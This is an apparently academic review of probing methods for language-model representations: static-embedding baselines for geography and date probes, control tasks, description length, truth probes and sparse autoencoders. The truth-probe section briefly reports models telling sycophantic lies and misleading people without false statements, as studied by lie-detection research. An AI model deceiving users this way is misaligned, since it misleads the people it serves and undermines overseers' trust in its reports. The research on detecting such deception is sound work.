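Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs a language model. He used the same places, historical figures and kind of probe, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order.

On places, these averages scored an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the embedding, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models. On death years, they scored 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. So a probe gets more than half of Llama-2's R² from fixed word associations. The vectors that Llama-2 assigns to tokens before any processing did no better than static embeddings, even when Barenholtz averaged them over the whole name, so Llama-2's advantage arises in the layers that process these vectors.

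Those layers can identify which place or person a name refers to, but an average of word vectors can't, because "Washington" has one vector for the state, the city and the president. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares all the methods on the places and people that have such a vector. The middle columns show how well each method orders places within their own country, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and how far a typical prediction is from the truth.

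| | R² for places (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
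| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors predicted death years about as well as Llama-2-7B did. For places, they matched the R² of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller and older language model, but Pythia's typical error was half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia must usually have been closer but occasionally very wrong.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the article vectors in one respect, because the right article has already been chosen, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places. An article about a town normally says where the town is and links to its neighbours, so a vector that summarises the surrounding words and links will contain a good deal of stated geography. "Word association" here therefore includes traces of many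 true sentences about the world.

Other associations have much less to do with geography. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of eastern or western places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. A probe can use spelling to tell that a place is probably not in America, which would get its longitude roughly right.

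### What a country label can explain

Barenholtz also tested how much country labels alone could explain, using a hypothetical predictor that is given only a place's country and predicts the average position of the places in that country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any of the language models. An R² of 0.9 is therefore no evidence that a model has any geography finer than countries. Llama-2-7B's predictions improved when Barenholtz replaced each one with the average prediction for the place's country.

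Another of Barenholtz's results makes it less clear that the low figures for order within countries mean the models mostly sort places by country. He removed from the activations everything that a country label could predict, which reduced the R² to almost nothing, and then trained a new probe on what was left. For Llama-2-7B, the new probe's correlation with the true order within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe had evidently missed some of the local geography in the activations, probably because a probe that minimises squared error gains most by getting the countries right. When Barenholtz also removed what static embeddings could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 seems to have some local geography that those static embeddings lack, though it is far from a precise map.

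For historical figures, a predictor that knows only the century scores 1.00 after rounding, and no method usefully ordered people within a century. This is weaker evidence against an internal timeline than it looks, because the dataset covers nearly 2,800 years and knowing the century already gives most of the answer. Llama-2-7B's typical error was also about 95 years, and even a real timeline with errors that large could not order people within a century.

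### Leaving out a continent

If a network has a real map, we might expect a probe trained on places in Europe, Africa and Asia to work in the Americas too. Barenholtz left out each continent in turn, and every method failed. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 on latitude and −0.64 on longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. When he left out periods of history, the language models did a little better than static embeddings, with Llama-2-7B scoring 0.19 and GloVe −0.11.

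The probe could have failed on continents even if the network's map were accurate. Suppose a network stored every longitude perfectly, as a point on a circle, and someone trained a linear probe on places spread evenly from 20° west to 150° east. The best such probe would put London within a degree of its true longitude, but it would put New York, which is at 74° west, at about 18° east, the longitude of Stockholm. The probe would misplace New York because it fitted a straight scale to part of a circle. The failure on continents is therefore evidence against a network that stores latitude and longitude along straight directions, but not against one with a good map in a curved format, the format Karkada and colleagues predict.

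Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had the same difficulty with countries left out of their training data. A fairer test would use a probe that can fit a curved surface, but such a probe could also learn more of the geography from its training labels instead of reading it from the network.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz found that static word embeddings also explain much of researchers' success at decoding inner states from language models. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported in 2026 that the activations of 25 models separate sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from similar sentences about other things. The usual measure is the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, where guessing gives 0.5. The models got 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged static word embeddings got 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences but, unlike the models, were poor at telling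 pain from intense pleasure or excitement.

For emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues used stories that never name the emotion a character feels, to make sure they were finding the concept and not the word. Barenholtz used stories that another model had written to the same instructions, because the originals were not public. Given twelve emotions to choose from, averaged word vectors picked the right one 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a uniform guess. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still contain "arrest", "fired" and other words that tend to accompany it.

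These comparisons show that decoding pain or grief from a sentence about it is weak evidence of an inner state, but they do not show that models lack such states. They also do not weaken the evidence from experiments in which the same researchers changed the activations and the models behaved differently, because a static embedding has no behaviour to compare.

### Two readings of the same result

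Goodfire's researchers argue that a network's geometry reflects the world because all training data is "downstream of our heavily structured reality". A network with limited parameters has to compress its data, and the efficient way to do so is to reproduce the structure that generated it. On this reading, the network learns about the world through word associations. Barenholtz replies, in effect, that a probe can succeed on those associations alone, so a successful probe can't show that the network has built anything beyond them. He doesn't claim that language models have no model of the world.

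The two positions agree more than they seem to. If static embeddings contain a blurred map, then text does transmit geography, as Goodfire says. The months are the best case for this, because a complete explanation connects the seasons to the words people use, and those words to the ring. The ring therefore seems to have something to do with the year.

But Goodfire's argument is too general to show which parts of a network's geometry match the world. The kink at the Second World War and British spellings also come from the world, so that origin doesn't distinguish them from the calendar. The argument also doesn't show that the network reasons with the structure it has inherited. Llama-3.1-8B has the ring but adds months as ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that when it added twelve months or fewer, most of its mistakes were on sums that run past December, although on a ring, going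 from December to February is no harder than going from March to May.

The association reading also has a weakness, which is that its defenders can attribute any advantage a language model has over static embeddings to richer associations, learned from more text and sensitive to context. They need to say what associations could not do, or no result could count against their reading. Barenholtz partly addresses this by asking for tests in which a property conflicts with the words that usually accompany it.

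Many studies still leave out the comparison. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, defined a time axis as the difference between the vectors of texts written at opposite ends of a period, and used it to put presidential speeches and news articles in date order. For the news articles, they planned to rule out noise with a control that used randomly chosen texts. That control can't rule out vocabulary as the explanation, because news from 2020 and news from 2025 mention different people and events. An axis made from them would put articles in order even if it only reflected which names were current.

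### When the text and the world disagree

Some places are not where their associations in text suggest. Nevada lies east of California, but Reno, in Nevada, is farther west than Los Angeles. A network that went only by the state would get this pair wrong. The Falkland Islands lie off Argentina but have British institutions, spelling and currency. If a model's activations put the islands' capital, Stanley, somewhere between Britain and South America, that would favour Barenholtz's reading. If they put it in the South Atlantic, and also placed many similar cases correctly, a map would be the better explanation. One or two successes would prove little, because articles about the Falklands also mention Argentina and penguins, and those associations could be enough to place the islands correctly.

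A prompt can deliberately contradict the real order of the days. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave a model long sequences of weekday names in which days that are not neighbours in the real week followed one another. The ordinary ring stayed in the two most prominent directions of the activations, and the new arrangement appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model still predicted the new sequence well. David and Fomin stated a new order outright instead of giving examples, and in their largest model the stated order replaced the old one. A static embedding could not change in either way, because it gives "Monday" the same vector in every sentence. These experiments rule out fixed associations as a complete account of what the models do. They don't show that the decoded order comes from the world, though, because the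 real week had not changed and the models were following the prompt.

Learning that goes beyond direct co-occurrence also doesn't settle the question. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), models learned from speech to children in which each word had two tokens, one for the thing in the scene and one for the spoken word. Early in training, how much the scene helped a model predict a word depended on how often its two tokens had appeared together. Later improvements no longer followed those counts. The paper concludes that the models had come to rely on something richer. That may be so, but indirect associations can also produce much that direct ones don't predict. The ring of months, for example, survived in a static embedding without any counts for pairs of months.

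A world is easier to separate from the statistics of its text when researchers build both. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small networks that learned to predict the moves of a walker on a square grid. The walker moves at random but has to reach a given point after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles on three of the squares let the walker move only up or down, with the same odds on each square. Only one of the three is the finish, so their longer-term futures differ. A network that kept only the odds of the next move could treat the three squares as the same.

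In every version of the task, a linear probe could recover the walker's position and the time from a transformer's activations just after the attention step. By the last layer, the activations were closer to the odds of the next move. So the transformers represented where the walker was, which is more than they needed to predict the next move. Their architecture helped, because the probe recovered the position divided by the number of steps taken, which is the average step so far, and attention computes averages. Recurrent networks, which read one move at a time, predicted the moves equally well without representing the position as a separate stage.

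Cities without meaningful names offer a similar test for maps. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses the positions of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones in the Atlantic, and gives each a random number in place of a name. In a follow-up, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), models learn from statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" and never see a coordinate. The models can't infer a city's position from spelling, climate or currency. In most of the experiments, cities in the Americas also appear freely alongside cities elsewhere, so a model can learn little about which side of the Atlantic a city is on from the cities it appears with, and has to learn the geography from the content of the statements.

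In a setup like this, a researcher could make the text misleading by mentioning a few cities mostly alongside cities on another continent, while keeping all the stated distances true. A network that relied on association would place those few cities near the ones they are mentioned with, whereas a network that had built a map would place them according to the distances. The researcher could also repeat one false distance between two cities a thousand times, when all the other distances imply that the two are close. The model would probably learn to repeat the false number. Its answers about pairs of cities that the text never mentions together would be a better test, because the false number would distort those answers only if the model had used it to place the cities.

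## What a probe measures and what it adds

When a linear probe predicts the latitude of Paris from a language model's activations, the prediction depends on both what the model learned from text and what the probe learned from a list of correct latitudes. A high score doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate the two contributions, researchers first had to decide what a probe's score measures.

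### Why information is the wrong measure

The obvious answer is that a probe measures how much information the activations contain about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this idea literally. Let T be the part of speech of a word, S the sentence it appears in, and R the activations that the network computes from S. The mutual information between T and R is

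I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the part of speech, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has seen them.

The network computes its activations R from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, which can't add information about the property T that S lacked. So I(T; R) can't be greater than I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, an ideal reader can work out the sentence from the activations, so I(T; R) can't be smaller than I(T; S) either, and the two are equal. This is true of every network that gives each sentence different activations, so the amount of information depends on the language and the property, and doesn't distinguish one such network from another.

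Pimentel and colleagues assumed that a network produces different activations for different sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for transformers like GPT-2, with exceptions that have zero probability, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They also compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. The proof covers networks with random weights as well as trained ones. An untrained network therefore contains as much information about the latitude of Paris as Llama-2 does, and so does the word "Paris" itself, because an ideal reader already knows where every city is.

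Real probes have a limited form and limited training data, so their scores depend on how easy a property is to extract.

### Two bits, recorded in two ways

Suppose a system records two bits, and all four combinations are equally common. We want to know whether the bits differ. The last column of the table shows another way to record the same pairs, which keeps the first bit and replaces the second with 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

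| First bit | Second bit | Do they differ? | Recoded pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1, 0 |

A linear probe answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. With both weights at 1 and b at −0.5, it is right about the first three pairs and wrong about the last. Three out of four is the best a linear probe can do, because the conditions for getting all four right contradict each other. To get the two "yes" pairs right, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. To get the two "no" pairs right, neither b nor w₁ + w₂ + b can be positive, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, can't be positive.

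On the recoded pairs, a linear probe always gets the answer right by reading the second number. The recoding neither adds nor removes information, because it is reversible. Flipping the first bit whenever the second number is 1 gives back the original second bit. But that original bit is now harder to read, because it is 1 exactly when the two new numbers differ, and a linear probe gets it right only three times in four.

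In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that captures this change. Usable information, or V-information, replaces the ideal reader with the best probe from a chosen class, V. For linear probes that output probabilities, the original pairs contain no usable information about whether the bits differ. A probe that favors the right answer on three pairs must favor the wrong answer on the fourth so strongly that it does worse, on average, than if it answered 50% every time. The recoded pairs contain one bit of usable information, the maximum. A network can create usable information even though it can't create information about its input. Its later layers can benefit because, like linear probes, they start by taking weighted sums.

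A limited probe's score therefore measures format, but it can also be evidence of knowledge. Recoding the bits requires only simple logic, but encoding the latitude of Paris along a direction requires geographic information, which must have come from the network's training or the probe's.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, using 39,832 sentences that people had labelled with 45 tags. They then gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because ELMo could not have learned these tags, a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's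 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. With 10 hidden units, it still got 97.2% of the real tags right, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points. Most of the larger probe's capacity was evidently unnecessary for the real task.

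Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a token is, and that the probe was using this to look up the word's part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising is a large part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different problem. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that the probe could learn very little by itself, and it questions the assumption that random tags measure the probe alone. I think the paper is right, because a probe has to recognise "dog" in the activations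 to memorise a tag for it, so its control score also depends on how the network encodes words. Selectivity therefore measures the network and probe together, and a high control score shows what the probe could have memorised, but not how it did the real task.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To test for this, the control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing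 scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' scores, though they could still depend on a shortcut that the control didn't test for.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the correct tag for each word, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a small batch of tags in full, and both train the same probe on them. The sender can then use the probe's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. After each batch, they retrain the probe on all the tags sent so far, until the receiver has every tag. The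 total number of bits sent, called the description length, is smaller if the probe learns the task from few examples than if it has to memorise the tags word by word.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. Layer 0 in the table refers to ELMo's word vectors before the model processes the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
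|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a fixed vector for "love" can't show whether it is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. But the random tags took far more bits to send. At this layer, accuracy was misleading in eight of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried, while description length was misleading in none.

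Description length still depends on the amount of data. Once a probe has memorised the tag for "dog", it can label a thousand more occurrences with few extra bits, so memorising takes fewer bits per word in a larger collection. The measure is useful for comparing two sets of activations on the same task and data, but it doesn't show whether a property is easy to extract because of the network's training or its architecture.

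### Untrained networks and simple inputs

Researchers probe a network with random weights to measure what the architecture contributes. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and randomised everything above them. On a larger collection of text, encoding the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with the first random layer and 192 with the first trained layer. So even a random layer made parts of speech easier to extract, presumably because it mixes in information from neighbouring words. Probes were almost as accurate on the random layer (95.7%) as on the trained one (97.8%).

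A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, so comparing the two doesn't show what training changed. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) copied one property at a time from a trained image network to a random one and measured how well a probe could rebuild a layer's input from its output. Copying the directions that the trained weights pick out usually made the input easier to rebuild, while copying how strongly the weights amplify different directions made it harder. Training therefore had effects that partly cancelled out, and a single comparison with a random network would have hidden them.

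Untrained networks also can't show how much a probe could have learned from the input text. Static word embeddings are one baseline for this, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses even simpler ones, such as counts of short letter sequences in a name. The score from such features is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, which puts Pimentel and colleagues' limit to practical use. Garg then calculates the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

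(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of several imaginary scientific studies. When the studies became noisier, a probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between them before the change and 82% after it. R² fell because the data had become less informative, not because the networks' representations had got worse, and the networks used the data about as well as before.

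Garg also rescored some well-known probes of language models. Letter sequences alone predicted the coordinates of places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset with an R² of 0.61, but their Llama-2 probes closed 63% to 77% of the remaining gap. For places in New York City, letter sequences scored 0.33 and the largest model's probe scored 0.36, a difference within the margin of error. Another set of probes, which predicted users' age, gender, education and income group from Llama-2's activations, scored 94% to 98%, while a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 92% to 98%.

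A high floor doesn't show that the network lacks the property. Garg says that the scores for users' attributes can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation, because the conversations were written to reveal those attributes. The ceiling for language models is also a guess. Garg sets it at a perfect score, which can make a probe look worse than it is.

### Small probes or large ones

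Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most powerful probe available, because any real probe gives only a lower limit on the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a closer one. A weak probe may fail because it can't decode the format, as when a linear probe fitted to part of a circle of longitudes puts New York near Stockholm. They also see no difference between a probe that learns a task and one that finds the structure in the activations, since either way the activations must contain the information the task requires.

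Their own results show the difficulty with this position. They used deep probes on BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages. In several of these, including Turkish and Finnish, the probes appeared to find less information about parts of speech in BERT than in static word embeddings. A perfect probe would find at least as much in BERT, because it could identify the word from BERT's activations and look up its static vector. The deep probes were evidently still measuring how easy the information was to extract, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also says that a perfect probe would tell us about language and nothing about the representations. The case for large probes is therefore strongest when the goal is to learn about language.

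Small probes are useful because their success is harder to explain by what they learned themselves. Their success also shows that the property is in a format later layers could use with little further work. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) use the extreme case, probes that aren't trained at all. They choose random directions before the network's training starts and check how closely positions along them match a property, in this case how difficult each example will be for the finished network. Since the directions stay fixed, any change in the match must come from the network. The match improved as networks learned to estimate the slope of surfaces or fill in missing parts of pictures, but hardly changed as they learned to classify images. The scores of trained linear probes sometimes changed differently during training.

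But no probe is neutral. A linear probe favours properties that lie along directions, and the choice of coordinates can affect which properties do. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, avoids labels by sorting a video model's activations into eight groups. Liu acknowledges that the number of groups and the tendency to form clusters are still biases of the method, so it is hard to accept the paper's further claim that any structure it finds comes entirely from the video model.

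I think the two sides are right about different claims. A researcher should use a small probe to show that a network has a property in a readily usable format, since a large probe might have computed the property itself. But if she wants to suggest that the property is not readily available, she needs a large probe, because a small one might have missed it. A conclusion depends less on the choice of probe if it holds for every size. Spiridonov and colleagues used a range of sizes and found that larger probes often recovered more, but the smallest and largest agreed in 18 of 20 cases on whether training had made a layer's input easier or harder to recover.

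### Truth probes and the researcher's labels

Even with an ideal choice of probe, the researcher must still decide what to look for and label the examples. This causes the clearest problems for truth probes, which are meant to show whether a language model treats a statement as true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues used no such labels, but looked for a probe whose answers to a statement and its negation were consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. In particular, probes trained on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions.

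The two-bit example suggests a reason. Suppose an early layer records one bit for whether a city and a country go together and a second for whether the sentence contains "not". "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, while "Paris is in Japan" is false and "Paris is not in Japan" is true. A statement is true when exactly one of the two bits is 1. If the training examples contain no negations, a probe can get a perfect score by reading only the first bit, but it will be wrong about every negated statement.

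*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in probes trained on simple factual statements. They were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, they got almost every answer wrong in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers. The early probes were probably detecting whether the things mentioned in a statement go together, even though the researchers had labelled the examples "true" and "false". By the middle layers, the model seems to have combined that information with the negation, much as the recoding combines the two bits.

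Other results also suggest that some probes detect more than association. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on translations between Spanish and English. Garg found that word and letter patterns learned from the number comparisons were useless for the translations, with an accuracy of 49%, whereas the published probes reached 97%. The same kind of patterns scored 97% to 99% within the number comparisons, so transfer to a different subject was much better evidence than a high score on the comparisons would have been.

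*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user. The probes transferred better in versions of the model without chat training, so chat training seems to have changed how the model represents such lies. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that negating statements left its probes' scores unchanged, but concludes that representations of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles familiar text. A general representation of truth could exist even when transfer fails, because a probe trained on narrow examples may have found a different direction that works equally well on those examples.

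The labels also restrict what a probe can find. A probe with only the labels "true" and "false" must assign one of them to every statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) instead uses a probe with more than two classes. "False" also differs from "deceptive", since *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

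Burns and colleagues' method still depends on the researcher's choice, because adding "not" to a statement usually reverses whether most people would agree with it, as well as whether it is true. A researcher could separate the two by testing the probe on popular mistakes, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a probe for truth accepted most such claims, it would probably be detecting what people tend to say.

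## What sparse autoencoders assume about the features they find

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders need no labels, so many researchers hoped they would identify the features a network uses, including ones nobody had thought to look for. But an activation can be broken into parts in infinitely many ways, and a sparse autoencoder's design biases it toward some of them.

### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of items, each with its own direction in activation space. For an activation h, an encoder computes a score for every item, and a nonlinear step, σ, sets most of the scores to zero. A decoder then multiplies the direction of each active item by its score and adds up the results:

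z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of scores, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and the Ws and bs are weights and offsets that training adjusts. The dictionary usually has many more items than the activation has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 items for activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma 2 2B.

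In the simplest design, σ replaces negative scores with zero, a step known as ReLU, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the scores)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that keeps most items inactive, and a larger λ makes it stricter.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The training objective favours the second description only because its penalty is 5λ, compared with 7λ for the first.

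To label an item, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. They then score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict where else the item is active.

The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect sparse autoencoders to find a network's own features. A network may need to represent far more things than its activations have dimensions, and it can do so with overlapping directions if only a few are in use at once. If networks work like this, each activation can be accurately described using a few directions, and a method that looks for such short descriptions might find the right one. Early work on small transformers, including *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), was encouraging, and researchers found dictionary items for DNA sequences and legal terms.

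Korznikov and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial activations built exactly as the hypothesis describes. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each autoencoder had as many items as there were directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, and changing the encoder can affect whether it finds the right ones.

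### What each encoder can pick out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why the encoder matters so much by describing its nonlinear step as a projection, which replaces the list of scores with the nearest list that meets some constraint. If the scores are (2, −1, 0.5), the nearest list without negative numbers is (2, 0, 0.5), which is what ReLU gives. TopK also limits how many scores can be above zero. With a limit of one, it gives (2, 0, 0).

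A ReLU item is active wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant in which each item has its own learned threshold. In TopK, an item's score must also be among the k highest. Ignoring offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so TopK works best when concepts differ in angle. Because k is the same for every activation, TopK also suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

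Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points that stood for concepts. They measured how well each item matched a cluster with the F1 score, which is 1 if the item is active on every point in the cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU items scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. A second experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when its limit on active items exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other types of autoencoder used more items for clusters with more dimensions.

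The researchers also designed an alternative called SpaDE. Its encoder computes the squared distance between the activation and a point stored for each item. The items' values are then the list of non-negative numbers, adding up to 1, that is closest to the negatives of these distances. If the squared distances to three stored points are 1, 1.5 and 4, the values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If they are 1, 3 and 4, the values are 1, 0 and 0, so the number of active items can vary. SpaDE's best items scored 1 on both the easy cluster and the hard one. But SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes split one cluster into two.

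Combining items can make up for some of these limits. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved when a group of ReLU items can pick out a concept by all being active at once. A group can do this if no other points lie inside the concept's convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would form if stretched tightly around the concept's points. For a single item, the convex hull of all the other points must also not overlap the concept's. In one experiment where other clusters surrounded the target, the F1 score rose from 0.405 with one ReLU item to 0.887 with seven.

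Each month lies on the outside of the month ring, so a straight line in the ring's plane can separate any single month from the others, which makes a ReLU item for May possible. But if the activations for other words lay in the middle of the ring, no item or group of items could use that plane to pick out months in general.

The encoder can also create relationships between concepts. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on overlapping clusters with no hierarchy among them, yet some clusters appeared to contain others. The angle between two features also depends partly on the autoencoder's design. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that if the encoder and decoder have to share the same directions and there are no offsets, training pushes features that are active together towards right angles. With fewer constraints, these features can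 overlap more.

### Rings found with straight directions

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the rings of days and months, even though each dictionary item is a single direction. They first had to define what makes a feature two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. The ring of months can't be split in either way. If a month's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and for most months both coordinates are nonzero.

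The penalty favours covering a ring with many items. Suppose a ring has a radius of 1 and two items point along its axes. A position on the ring halfway between them needs a score of about 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while an item that points straight at it needs a score of only 1. The dictionary therefore tends to acquire many items that point to different parts of the ring, with neighbouring items pointing in similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped items by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

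The rings are better evidence because the method that found them favours separate straight directions and has no built-in preference for circles. The grouping step also makes assumptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity of direction was a poor guide to which items belonged together for colours, weekdays and temperatures. A better guide was whether the items tended to be active together or to exclude one another.

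### Curves cut into pieces

Bhalla and colleagues studied how five types of autoencoder handle curved structures in Llama-3.1-8B. An autoencoder could capture a curve with a few features that are active all along it and whose activations change smoothly, or with many features that each respond to one short stretch. They found a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant features covered each structure. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that responded to years with the same last digit and others that responded to years in the same decade.

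TopK autoencoders divided the space around the ring of weekdays by angle, while those with the ordinary penalty used flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts. The borders between "Monday" and "Tuesday" items therefore depend partly on the type of encoder.

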